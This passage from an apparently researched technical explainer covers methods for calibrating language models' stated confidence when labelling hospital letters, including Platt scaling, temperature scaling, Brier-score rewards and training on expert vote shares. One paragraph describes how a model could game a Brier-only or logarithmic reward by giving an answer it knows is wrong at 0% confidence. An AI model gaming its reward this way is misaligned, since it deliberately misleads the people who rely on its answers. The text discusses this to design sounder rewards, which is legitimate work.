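Token probability falls to some extent when sources contradict each other. *Contradiction to Consensus* (2026) checked claims against PubMed, Google and Wikipedia, and found that token probability was highest when all three agreed and lowest when none did. But each verdict was based on only one source, so token probability may have been low because the individual sources were vague, rather than because the model detected the disagreement.

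Most of the evidence suggests that contradictions between sources do little to lower verbalised confidence. In the *NOVA* experiments, adding contradicting passages barely changed it, even though the answers became much less accurate. A team that reviews only low-confidence answers would therefore probably miss many conflicts. This evidence comes from small open models and fabricated contradictions, so a newer model could do better.

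These studies show that models are often confident and wrong when sources conflict. None of them compared a model's confidence with the votes of an expert panel that had read the same documents, so they don't show whether confidence falls in the cases that experts can't settle.

### Testing pairs of letters in both orders

A hospital can test this with 120 pairs of letters: 40 with a conflict that experts can settle, 40 with a conflict they disagree on, and 40 with no conflict. The team can sort conflicts into the first two groups only after experts have read the letters, so it will need to start with more pairs than it keeps.

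1. Give five cardiologists the same two letters that the model will see, with no other records. Show each order to about half of them, since people may be influenced by order too. Each records a label, whether the letters conflict, and what settled the conflict, if anything did.
2. Ask the model about each letter separately. If it doesn't answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other, it has misread a letter, and its confidence on the pair says little about how it handles conflict.
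3. Give the model both letters in both orders, in separate requests.
4. Ask it to report the conflict separately from its confidence.

The prompt could read:

> Read both letters. First state whether they support different answers to "Does the patient have heart failure?" ("conflict": yes or no). If they do, give any reason to prefer one letter, such as a later date or a better test, or write "none". Then choose a label, "yes" or "no". Finally, estimate how many out of 100 cardiologists who read these two letters would choose each label. Reply with JSON only, in this order: conflict, reason, label, yes, no.

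The conflict question should cover only whether the letters disagree. *ConflictScore* (2026) uses a suitable definition, in which at least one document supports the claim and at least one contradicts it, however reliable they are. Reliability should affect the label and the confidence. If the cardiologists agree that a four-year-old letter no longer applies, the ideal reply reports a conflict and still gives "yes" a confidence of nearly 100.

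The team can then calculate the precision and recall of the model's conflict reports, using the cardiologists' reports as the standard. The 40 agreeing pairs will show how often the model reports a conflict that isn't there. The team should also compare the model's confidence estimates with the vote shares, separately for settled and divided pairs. A model that gives "yes" a confidence of 95 on both may look well calibrated on the settled pairs but will be badly overconfident on the divided ones.

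Measuring how often the model's label changes with the order of the sources requires no expert labels. If the label changes for 8 of the 40 divided pairs, the rate is 20%, with a 95% interval of 10% to 35%. A cardiologist should review each of those 8 pairs, whatever confidence the model stated.

Averaging the model's confidence across the two orders is an easy correction. If the model gives "yes" 90 in one order and 20 in the other, the average is 55, which reflects its uncertainty better than either number. Averaging can't help when the model makes the same confident mistake in both orders, so the team should also check the averages against the vote shares.

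As a final check, the team can add a copy of one letter, marked as a copy, to some of the pairs. The copy would give the cardiologists no reason to change their votes, so if the model's estimate moves towards the copied letter, the team should remove duplicates before the model reads a patient's file.

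## Correcting the scores with a sample of expert labels

The simplest recalibration replaces each stated confidence with the percentage of answers at that confidence that were right. On the 200 hospital letters, this changed 95, 70 and 40 to 80, 65 and 40, which reduced ECE to 0 and the Brier score to 0.1775 but left AUROC at 0.61. The correction will do worse on new letters because it partly reflects chance patterns in the original ones.

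### Four ways to fit the map

Statisticians call this method histogram binning. If a model states many different values, the team first groups neighbouring values into bins. Each bin needs enough labels, and the ten letters at 40% were too few.

Isotonic regression adds the rule that a higher stated confidence never gets a lower corrected value. It starts with the share of right answers at each stated confidence and merges neighbours that break the rule. If answers given with 70% confidence were right 65% of the time and those given with 80% confidence only 55% of the time, both would get the same corrected value, the average of the two shares weighted by the number of answers. The method can fit almost any rising curve, but with few labels the shape of that curve is partly due to chance.

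Temperature scaling and Platt scaling fit a formula instead. Both convert the confidence c to log odds and convert the result back at the end:

logit(c) = ln(c ÷ (1 − c)), σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Temperature scaling divides the log odds by a single number T:

corrected confidence = σ(logit(c) ÷ T)

With T = 2, 95% becomes 81%, 70% becomes 60% and 40% becomes 45%. A T above 1 pulls every confidence towards 50%, and a T below 1 pushes every confidence away from it, but no T can move a confidence from one side of 50% to the other. (If the model states a probability for every label, temperature scaling raises each one to the power 1/T and divides by their total. With three labels, the limit is then 33%.)

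Platt scaling has a slope a and a shift b:

corrected confidence = σ(a · logit(c) + b)

The shift b can move a confidence across 50%. With a = 0.5 and b = −1.5, 95% becomes 49%. Temperature scaling is the special case where b is 0, so *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) finds little reason to restrict the correction to one number. The usual fit uses the a and b that make the observed right and wrong answers most probable. Platt scaling can work with fewer labels than binning because every labelled letter helps to fit the same two numbers.

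A stated confidence of 100% has infinite log odds, so the team has to lower it first, to 99% for example. *Pinocchio* (2026) avoids the problem by using the stated confidence in the regression instead of its log odds. It also keeps the output of isotonic regression between 1% and 99%, so that a short run of right answers doesn't produce a corrected confidence of 100%.

### Fitting on one half and testing on the other

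1. Split the labelled letters at random into two halves. Keep letters about the same patient together, since the model may repeat a mistake about that patient.
2. Fit the map on the first half, using only the stated confidence and whether each answer was right.
3. Apply the map unchanged to the second half, and compare ECE, the Brier score and AUROC with their values before the correction.
4. If the map passes, refit it on all the letters before using it.

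Suppose the first 100 letters happen to include 62 right answers out of 75 at 95% stated confidence, 14 out of 20 at 70%, and 1 out of 5 at 40%. The second 100 then have 58 out of 75, 12 out of 20, and 3 out of 5.

| Map | 95 becomes | 70 becomes | 40 becomes | ECE, first half | ECE, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 70 | 40 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Binning | 83 | 70 | 20 | 0 | 0.08 |
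| Platt scaling | 84 | 61 | 43 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Temperature scaling | 84 | 61 | 44 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

Binning fits the first half perfectly but reproduces a chance result in the five letters at 40%. The two formulas give those letters little influence and do slightly better on the second half. Isotonic regression would give the same result as binning here, because the shares already rise with stated confidence.

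Results on real data are similar. *Wired for Overconfidence* fitted all four maps to half of a model's stated confidences and tested them on the other half. For Llama 3.2 3B on short factual questions, ECE fell from 0.568 to 0.008 with Platt scaling, 0.075 with isotonic regression, 0.147 with binning and 0.302 with temperature scaling. On exam questions, where ECE started at only 0.176, temperature and Platt scaling both reduced it to below 0.03, but binning raised it to 0.232. With larger fitting samples, the choice between Platt scaling, isotonic regression and binning makes little difference. In *Fine-grained Approaches*, their ECEs differed by at most 0.03. Platt scaling is a sensible default, because *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found it the most consistent choice for confidence expressed through hedging.

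Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, often got large improvements from just 50 labelled examples, although they corrected token probabilities on maths problems. They needed more examples on the easier problems, because a small sample contained few errors to learn from. They suggest fitting the correction on a sample chosen to include more errors. A team that did this with hospital letters would have to weight the sample to match the true proportions, or the correction would overestimate the error rate.

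Confirming that a correction helps can take more labels than fitting it. In *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compare the original and corrected scores answer by answer on held-out labels, and keep the original scores unless there is strong evidence that the correction lowers the squared error. Suppose 80, 65 and 40 are exactly the right values for the archive. The correction then lowers the Brier score by 0.017 on average, but with 100 test letters the standard error of that difference is about 0.011, so a team could easily see no improvement. With 400 test letters, the standard error would be about 0.005.

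### An audit of 14 social-science measures

*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (Wang, Deng and Yang, 2026) is the largest test of recalibration on labelling tasks. Eight models rated texts from 0 to 100 on 14 measures with human annotations, such as politeness, humour and how typical a description is of a political party. Ratings will rarely match the human score exactly, so the researchers counted a rating as correct if it was within a set distance of that score, for example 10 points. They asked each model for the probability that its rating was within that distance, then calculated ECE as usual.

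The stated confidences were far too high. ECE averaged over the 14 measures ranged from 0.342 for GPT-5 nano to 0.540 for a small Mistral model. GPT-5 mini's ranking of the texts had the highest correlation with the human annotators' ranking, at 0.605, but its ECE was 0.466.

Some of this error may come from the scale, because the researchers converted the human hate speech scores from a different scale by stretching them to run from 0 to 100. GPT-5 mini's ratings correlated at 0.627 with those scores, yet its ECE was 0.780. A model could put the texts in roughly the right order and still miss nearly every score by more than the tolerance. In that case, correcting the ratings would be more useful than correcting the confidence.

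The researchers then fitted corrections on 1,000 texts for each of nine measures. These are the averages for the stated confidence of the four larger models:

| Model | ECE, original | ECE, Platt | ECE, temperature | Brier, original | Brier, Platt | Brier, temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.533 | 0.031 | 0.256 | 0.485 | 0.157 | 0.249 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.403 | 0.023 | 0.251 | 0.376 | 0.161 | 0.258 |
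| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.431 | 0.024 | 0.212 | 0.419 | 0.193 | 0.251 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 0.517 | 0.018 | 0.225 | 0.493 | 0.179 | 0.250 |

Platt scaling is much better on both metrics. It had the lower average Brier score for all 16 combinations of model and confidence signal that Wang and colleagues tested. When the results are broken down by measure, only those for central-bank statements, which had the fewest texts, were mixed, with each method ahead in eight of the 16 comparisons. Yet Wang and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion about the Brier score, contradicting their own results. They write that Platt scaling's Brier scores are "disproportionately high" and that temperature scaling is "strictly superior" because it preserves the model's discriminative power.

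The temperature-scaled Brier scores are all close to 0.25 because a system that always states 50% has a squared error of 0.25 whether it is right or wrong. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proves that no temperature can calibrate a model that always states more than 50% and is right less than half the time. The best that temperature scaling can do is lower every stated confidence to 50%. This happened in eight of Shen's 22 combinations of a small open model and a question set, and it very probably happened to most of the social-science ratings too.

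### What a narrow range of scores costs

Platt scaling can squeeze the scores into a narrow band around the model's overall accuracy, a problem Wang and colleagues call "resolution collapse". This does less harm than they suggest. If a model states 85%, 90% and 95%, and Platt scaling turns these into 24%, 25% and 26%, the order stays the same. AUROC is therefore unchanged, and a team can still send the least confident answers to an expert first. Shen proves that this holds for any strictly increasing map. Platt scaling fails to preserve the order only if the fitted slope is zero or negative. The slope was positive in all 22 of Shen's fits but negative in one of the 15 that Ma and colleagues report, so it is worth checking.

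A narrow band usually means that the stated confidence contained little information to begin with. GPT-5 mini's ratings of argument quality seem to have been within the tolerance only about 4% of the time. Always stating 4% would give a Brier score of about 0.037. The Platt-scaled confidence scored 0.039, compared with 0.582 for the original confidence. Platt scaling lost nothing useful, and the corrected confidence at least shows how rarely the ratings can be trusted.

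After the correction, a rule such as "accept everything above 90%" will accept nothing, so the team has to choose a new cut-off. Rounding to whole percentages can also merge scores that used to differ, and isotonic regression merges them even without rounding. In Shen's tests, it reduced an average of 20 confidence levels to about five, and in the worst cases to one.

### Distilling the ratings into a smaller classifier

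Wang and colleagues propose an alternative that needs no human labels for training. GPT-5 nano rates each text and gives a confidence in the rating, which falls into one of ten classes (11 for the central-bank texts). If the stated confidence is 80%, that class gets a probability of 80% and the other classes share the remaining 20%. The researchers then train BERT, a much smaller language model from 2018, to reproduce these probabilities, and use its output as the new confidence.

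Distillation lowered the average ECE across the nine measures from 0.403 to 0.228 and the average Brier score from 0.376 to 0.248. Platt scaling lowered them to 0.023 and 0.161. Distillation is therefore attractive only to a team without labels for fitting, and that team would still need some labels to check whether it had worked.

### Majority labels or individual votes

So far, all the maps for the hospital letters have been fitted to how often the model matches the majority label. If the confidence is meant to be the share of experts who agree, these maps will set it too high.

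In the earlier example with 100 documents, five experts were unanimous on 60 and split three to two on the rest. Suppose a model always chooses the majority label and states 95% confidence. A map fitted to the majority labels raises 95% to 100%, because the model's answers always match those labels. But only 84% of the individual votes agree with the model, so the correction makes its overconfidence worse.

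Tao, Luo and colleagues demonstrate this with an artificial dataset of three clusters of points. The points in the two outer clusters each have one undisputed label. In the middle cluster, 70% of annotators would choose one label and 30% another, so the majority label is always the first. The researchers trained a small classifier on the majority labels and then fitted a temperature to them. The fitted temperature was T = 0.62, which raises confidence. ECE against the majority label fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, while ECE against a randomly drawn annotator rose from 6.26% to 9.64%. Platt scaling and binning had almost the same effect, and the remaining error was concentrated in the middle cluster.

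The damage was milder on more realistic data. In all eight main tests, temperature scaling fitted to majority labels brought confidence closer to the annotator distribution but left a large gap. For RoBERTa on the ChaosNLI sentence pairs, it lowered ECE against a random annotator from 27.8% to 10.6%, while the same method fitted to the annotators' vote shares lowered it to 3.2%. More flexible maps fitted to the majority labels did no better than temperature scaling on these pairs, which suggests that the majority labels were what limited the correction.

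The researchers also fitted the temperature to one randomly chosen annotation per item. This gave 2.8% on the same test, and in all eight tests the result was within 0.6 percentage points of the fit to full vote shares. With only one number to fit, the noise in single votes averages out over many items. A hospital could therefore pick a cardiologist at random to label each letter used for fitting. If the same cardiologist labelled them all, the map would reflect that person's habits. The team would still need several votes per letter in the test set to check whether the corrected confidence follows disagreement on individual letters.

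These experiments used the internal probabilities of image and language-inference classifiers, and none tested verbalised confidence. The annotators for the two sets of skin images were simulated. The argument about the target applies to any confidence score, but the gains could be smaller for a model that states the same few numbers for everything.

Tao and colleagues also describe a version that needs only majority labels and estimates how much annotators disagree from the model's own uncertainty. It worked well in most of their tests but barely helped in one. It looks risky for stated confidence, because several of the studies that compared models' confidence with human disagreement found that confidence hardly drops where people disagree.

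To fit Platt scaling to votes, the team can enter each document once per expert and mark the model's answer right if that expert agreed with it. In the example with 100 documents, a stated confidence of 95% then becomes 84%. This is correct on average, but it is 16 points too low for the unanimous documents and 24 points too high for the split ones, because a correction based only on stated confidence gives every document at 95% the same score.

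### Separate maps for difficult documents

Dey and colleagues divide a confidence score's squared error into three parts: noise that no available information could remove, differences in accuracy among answers with the same score, and the gap between each score and the average accuracy of the answers that receive it. Recalibration with a single map can remove only the last part. In their example, a model states 80% confidence for every answer and is right on 80% of them, but all its mistakes confuse minutes with hours. ECE is 0, even though anyone who looked at the questions could predict the errors.

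The same thing can happen with the sample that included extra difficult letters. Suppose the team weights those letters to match their share of the archive and fits a single calibration map, which lowers every confidence by about 12 points.

| Kind of letter | Average stated confidence | After one map | Right | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 88% | 76% | 80% | −4 points |
| Ambiguous | 80% | 68% | 60% | +8 points |
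| Incomplete | 88% | 76% | 50% | +26 points |
| Conflicting | 85% | 73% | 55% | +18 points |

The gaps average almost exactly zero when weighted by their share of the archive. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) describes this pattern using the example of a model that is overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about state capitals, but looks perfectly calibrated overall.

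The team could fit a separate Platt map for each kind of letter, which means estimating eight numbers. A cheaper compromise shares the slope and gives each kind k its own shift:

corrected confidence = σ(a · logit(c) + b_k)

This can also improve discrimination, because two letters with the same stated confidence may now get different corrected scores. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (Voss, 2026) added features such as table size and question complexity to Platt scaling. For Llama 3.3 70B, the standard maps left AUROC at 0.518, while the extended version raised it to 0.619. In the hospital example, the kind of letter alone would give an AUROC of 0.61 across the archive, and the stated confidence did no better than that on the original 200 letters.

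Expert labels are the main expense. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), which corrects models that grade pairs of answers, required at least 30 labelled comparisons per group in one of its tests. That is very few, since estimating the model's accuracy to within about 10 points takes nearly 100 letters of each kind. Four kinds would need about 400 letters for fitting, plus more for testing. To save labels, the team can divide the letters into five parts, fit the correction on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing.

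The team must also be able to recognise the kind of letter without asking an expert, or it won't know which map to use. If a text search sorts new letters, the same search should sort the fitting sample, so that both contain the same kinds of sorting mistakes. Suppose experts sorted the fitting sample and identified every letter with a missing page, but the search identifies only half of such letters. The team would then apply the map for clear letters to the other half of the new incomplete letters, even though that map was fitted without any incomplete letters.

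For incomplete letters, the label the model chose may matter more to the correction than the kind of letter. In the deletion example, the model was about 90% confident both on the 21 letters it correctly labelled "not stated" and on the 18 for which it wrongly gave a diagnosis. One map for all incomplete letters would lower the confidence of both groups to about 54%. Separate shifts for "not stated" and for a diagnosis would raise the first group to near 100% and lower the second to near 0%. For conflicting letters, the correction could similarly use whether the model's label changes when the letters swap places.

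### When to refit

A map learns the habits of one model on one set of documents. In Shen's tests, a single temperature for all models and tasks left an average ECE of 0.157, and a separate one for each task barely helped (0.155). Fitting one for each combination of model and task brought it down to 0.072. (These averages cover the 14 combinations where temperature scaling could work at all.)

A calibration map fitted to one model can make another model's calibration much worse. Ma and colleagues fitted an isotonic map to Qwen3 4B and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B on the same set of maths problems. Llama's ECE rose from 0.17 to about 0.62. Transferring a map between easy and hard problems improved calibration in one direction and usually worsened it in the other.

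The team should refit the map after any change to the model, the prompt, the confidence scale or the wording of the labels. If the codebook and the documents haven't changed, the old expert labels are still valid, so the team can run the new model on the same letters and fit a new map without any more work from the experts.

A change in the documents takes more work to correct because it requires new labels. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that calibration is always relative to a particular mix of questions. If a new records system loses attachments and incomplete letters go from 8% to 20% of the archive, a single map will become overconfident even though the model behaves as before. Separate maps for each kind of letter can stay calibrated as long as the model's accuracy on each kind stays about the same.

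A small sample of new letters is enough to detect large shifts. With 50 letters, the standard error of the model's accuracy is about 6 points, so a drop of 15 points would probably show but a drop of 5 would not. The sample should come from all new letters, including those with high corrected confidence.

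## Training a model to state better-calibrated confidence

A recalibration map based only on stated confidence gives the same corrected score to every letter for which the model stated 95%. Training can change the stated number, so that the model gives 95% for some of those letters and 50% for others. This requires access to the model's weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and a rule that scores each stated confidence against the outcome.

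### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

A proper scoring rule is one that a model can't beat by stating more or less confidence than it should. The Brier score is proper. The earlier formula for its expected value, with q for the chance of being right and p for the stated confidence, takes three lines to derive:

expected loss = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= p² − 2pq + q

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the stated confidence, and the squared difference is zero only when p equals q. If the chance of being right is 70%, the average loss is 0.21 for a stated confidence of 70%, 0.27 for 95% and 0.30 for 100%.

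Some other penalties that look sensible don't reward a model for stating its true chance of being right. Suppose the loss were the plain distance between confidence and outcome, with outcomes scored 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A model that is right 70% of the time would have an average loss of 0.42 if it stated 70% and only 0.30 if it stated 100%, so training would push it towards 100%.

### ConfTuner

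Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, apply the Brier score to confidence that a model writes as text. Training needs a loss that changes gradually as the weights change, but a written number jumps from one value to another. ConfTuner therefore uses the probabilities of all the numbers the model could have written:

1. The model answers a question and reaches the point where it writes its confidence.
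2. The software reads the probability w(i) that the model assigns to writing each value i from 0 to 100.
3. It marks the answer right (1) or wrong (0) and calculates the average squared error over those values.
4. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss.

loss = Σ w(i) · (outcome − i ÷ 100)²

Suppose the model has a 60% probability of writing 90 as its confidence and a 40% probability of writing 50. The loss is then 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.586 for a wrong answer and 0.106 for a right one. The expected loss is lowest when the model puts all the probability on the value closest to the true chance of being right. Training requires no target confidence, only a label for whether each answer was right.

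The researchers trained three small open models on about 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of general-knowledge questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Training took four minutes on four graphics processors. These are the results on new HotpotQA questions:

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.480 | 0.041 | 0.688 | 0.738 |
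| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.631 | 0.421 | 0.686 | 0.718 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.677 | 0.103 | 0.520 | 0.791 |

Calibration improved greatly for two models, but Qwen remained badly overconfident. A small classifier that took Llama's internal state as input achieved most of Llama's gain without changing the model, reaching an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.058.

The researchers also trained Llama to rate answers from GPT-4o, whose weights they couldn't change. On HotpotQA, Llama's ratings had an ECE of 0.111, compared with 0.261 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence, but their AUROC was only slightly higher, at 0.721 compared with 0.702. A hospital that uses a closed model could likewise train a small open model to rate its answers.

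The ConfTuner experiments scored answers against a single answer key, with GPT-4o judging whether HotpotQA answers matched it. The models saw only the questions, so the results don't show how ConfTuner handles an ambiguous document.

### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier score from it:

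reward = outcome − (p − outcome)²

A right answer given with 95% confidence receives a reward of 0.9975, and a wrong one receives −0.9025. At 50% confidence, the rewards are 0.75 and −0.25. If the model states confidence p in an answer that has probability q of being right, its expected reward is q² − (p − q)². This is highest when p = q, where it equals q², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

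Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model could earn a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Even with the reward for correctness, the same strategy works if a logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, replaces the Brier score, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit and can outweigh the reward for being right. A deliberately wrong answer at 0% then earns 0, while an answer with an even chance of being right, stated at 50%, earns an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19.

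Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer from a third of the questions, both from another third, and neither from the rest, so this is a test on incomplete documents. They also tested the models on six other datasets.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
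|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right/wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right/wrong reward, confidence from a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After training with the usual reward, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Prompting that model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the new reward rather than the extra reasoning.

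An answer counted as correct only if it matched the original key, even when the necessary paragraphs were missing. The model learned to guess with low confidence because "not stated" would always have counted as wrong. A hospital whose experts use a "not stated" label would have to count it as correct for letters that lack the answer. Otherwise, training would discourage the model from using that label.

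Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used an equivalent reward on factual questions. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of errors they classed as strongly overconfident fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. They found that the original model's internal activity already contained a weak confidence signal, and that training mainly improved how the model turned that signal into a number. This fits Kumaran and colleagues' finding that a model evaluates its answer before anyone asks how confident it is.

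Later work changes the reward. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) points out that right and wrong answers earn the same reward when the stated confidence is 0%, and tests a version in which every right answer earns more than every wrong one. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model states while it is still reasoning.

Reinforcement learning may not be necessary for documents that experts have already labelled. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) recommends it where the only feedback is whether the chosen action was right, as when someone forwards a message to one department and never learns which other department would have been correct. With an expert label, the team can calculate the loss for every possible label directly. *SanSi* (2026) compared the two approaches on a model that outputs a probability for each label. Reinforcement learning, the more complicated method, had a slightly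 lower expected calibration error (ECE) in all three pairs of runs (0.064 to 0.093, against 0.079 to 0.100), and accuracy differed by less than one point.

### NOVA: training on noisy documents

As *NOVA* found, contradictory passages barely change the stated confidence of small open models, and irrelevant ones raise it. When ordinary search software supplied the passages, average ECE was above 0.4 for all four models. Prompting helped only a little, so the researchers built training examples from each model's own replies:

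1. They gave the model a HotpotQA question with three passages. Some sets combined the correct passage with at least one that contradicted it, some combined it with unhelpful passages, and some contained only unhelpful passages. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the noisy ones.
2. The model wrote several replies. In each, it judged whether every passage was useful and whether the set pointed to one answer, and then gave its answer and confidence.
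3. The researchers discarded replies that misjudged the passages or ignored their rules. The rules tell the model to ignore irrelevant passages, and to rely on its own knowledge when passages conflict or none is helpful.
4. From the remaining replies to each question, they kept the one with the lowest Brier score. They then balanced the kinds of passage sets and trained the model to imitate about 2,000 replies.

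Average ECE over four question sets fell from 0.37–0.44 to 0.26–0.34, and AUROC rose for all four models. The judgements about passages seem to matter, because ECE rose for two of the models when the researchers trained on the same answers and confidences without the reasoning. ECE also fell on passages from real search software, from 0.43–0.55 to 0.19–0.42. Accuracy held steady or improved for three of the four models.

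An ECE of 0.3 is still poor, and the fourth step may be partly responsible. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time. The reply with the lowest Brier score will be a correct one with confidence near 100%, so the model learns to state that confidence when it should state 50%. A proper scoring rule favors accurate confidence only if wrong answers count too, and selecting the best reply after scoring discards them.

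NOVA also treated a single answer key as the truth, and its contradictory passages were false. It therefore trains a model to be cautious about planted errors, but not about conflicts between two credible letters over which cardiologists disagree. A hospital could keep the procedure but replace the rule about relying on the model's own knowledge with its codebook's rules for conflicts, such as preferring the more recent scan.

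### Several acceptable answers

An answer key with one entry is also a problem when a question has more than one right answer. If a patient takes six drugs, "Name a drug the patient takes" has six right answers, and a reward based on a single entry would train the model to state low confidence in the other five.

Confidence based on repeated sampling has the same problem even without training. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking a model 20 times for an over-the-counter headache drug. If six replies name acetaminophen and 12 name ibuprofen, 90% of the replies are correct, but acetaminophen gets a confidence of only 30%.

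The researchers built a test of 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six correct answers, and had ten domain experts check the facts behind them. As the number of correct answers rose from one to six, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B rose from 48.0% to 61.7%, while confidence based on agreement between its sampled answers fell from 51.3% to 35.9%. Its stated confidence fell only from 94.8% to 92.3%, because it was far too high throughout. The fall in agreement was almost three times as large for the 70B model as for the 8B version, probably because the larger model knows more of the correct answers.

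Semantic Confidence Aggregation adds up the probabilities of several likely answers instead of using only one. If a model gives ibuprofen 60% and acetaminophen 30%, the confidence becomes 90%. The method requires token probabilities but no training. On a mix of questions with different numbers of answers, it separated right from wrong answers better than existing methods.

This correction works when any item on a list is a correct answer, but not when the label is contested. If the model gives "yes" 60% and "no" 40% on a hedged letter, adding them gives 100% and hides the ambiguity. A team has to know that the answers can all be right together before adding up their probabilities.

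### Rewarding agreement with a randomly drawn expert

For a contested label, the team can keep the Brier score and change the outcome it scores. If 70% of all cardiologists would record "no" for the hedged letter, scoring against the majority label of a five-person panel would teach the model to state 84%. Scoring against the label of one randomly drawn cardiologist should, by the same derivation, teach it to state 70%. A single label can't show that the letter is contested, but over many similar letters the average loss is lowest when the model states the true share.

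Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, tried almost exactly this on a different task. A model reads two chatbot responses, A and B, and states the probability that a rater would prefer B. The reward for a readable probability p is:

reward = 1 − (p − vote)²

The vote is 1 if a randomly drawn rater preferred B and 0 otherwise. The researchers proved that the reward is highest when p equals the share of raters who prefer B. This version needs no separate reward for a right answer because the probability always refers to B, so the model can't improve its score by choosing a bad answer.

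One experiment compared training on 50,000 pairs with one label each against training on 5,000 pairs with ten labels each, so both used 50,000 labels. The models trained on ten labels per pair learned to write the vote share directly. In the table, "error" is the mean squared difference between the model's probability and the vote share of ten raters.

| Method | Error, Gemma 2 9B | ECE, Gemma 2 9B | Error, Qwen2.5 7B | ECE, Qwen2.5 7B |
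|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability after reasoning, no training | 0.107 | 0.087 | 0.157 | 0.169 |
| Token probability with temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.083 | 0.117 | 0.153 |
| Training on ten labels per pair | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.114 | 0.134 |
| Training on one label per pair | 0.076 | 0.088 | 0.089 | 0.102 |

Of the training methods, training on single labels gave the smallest error for both models. The researchers credit the greater variety of examples, but the two groups also used different training algorithms, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of spreading the labels over more examples. For Gemma, temperature scaling had a slightly lower ECE than any form of training.

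The training also made the models less sensitive to the order of the responses. The examples included each pair in both orders, and Qwen's verdict stayed the same after a swap in 90% of cases, up from 64%. Sensitivity to order is a problem for conflicting letters too.

The raters were simulated, however. Gemini 2.5 Flash generated the votes by playing randomly chosen personas, and disagreement among those personas may not resemble disagreement among people. The researchers also tested the models on 1,000 comparisons judged by three human experts, but only against the majority verdict. Gemma matched that verdict 73.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. These figures don't measure whether the stated probabilities matched the experts' votes.

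In *SHALA-LLM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Omni 7B to state a probability for every label, and rewarded it for matching the vote shares of human annotators who were not experts. On ChaosNLI, which has 100 votes per sentence pair, they measured the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the vote shares with Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when the two are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

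| Training | Distance from vote shares | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.375 | 60.3% |
| Reward for the majority label | 0.477 | 69.9% |
| Reward for matching vote shares | 0.192 | 73.6% |
| The same, with more weight on contested pairs | 0.181 | 76.8% |

Rewarding the majority label made the model more accurate but moved its probabilities further from the votes. Rewarding the vote shares improved both accuracy and the match to the votes. This is the best evidence so far that the choice of target matters in training as well as in recalibration, and it is relevant here because ChaosNLI is full of ambiguous text.

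The extra weight on contested pairs is less convincing. The training algorithm divides rewards by their spread among replies to the same question, which should cancel almost any weight those replies share. Unanimous pairs get zero weight, so the main effect would be to exclude them from training, and a hospital would want to keep its clear letters.

A good average can also hide poor individual estimates. For one pair in the paper, annotators split 45% "definitely correct", 17% "neither" and 38% "definitely incorrect". The untrained model put 100% on "definitely incorrect". The trained model allowed for several readings but put 50% on "neither", the label annotators chose least often.

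The distance-based reward needs many votes per document. With only one vote per document and a true split of 70 to 30, the average reward would be highest when the model stated a share above 70%. The Brier score doesn't have this bias, so it is the better choice for a hospital that can afford only one reading per letter. To use it, the team would ask the model what share of cardiologists would record "yes", and have one randomly chosen cardiologist read each training letter. Neither study trained a model on the votes of experts who had read the same documents, so this would be a new experiment.

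### New subjects and side effects

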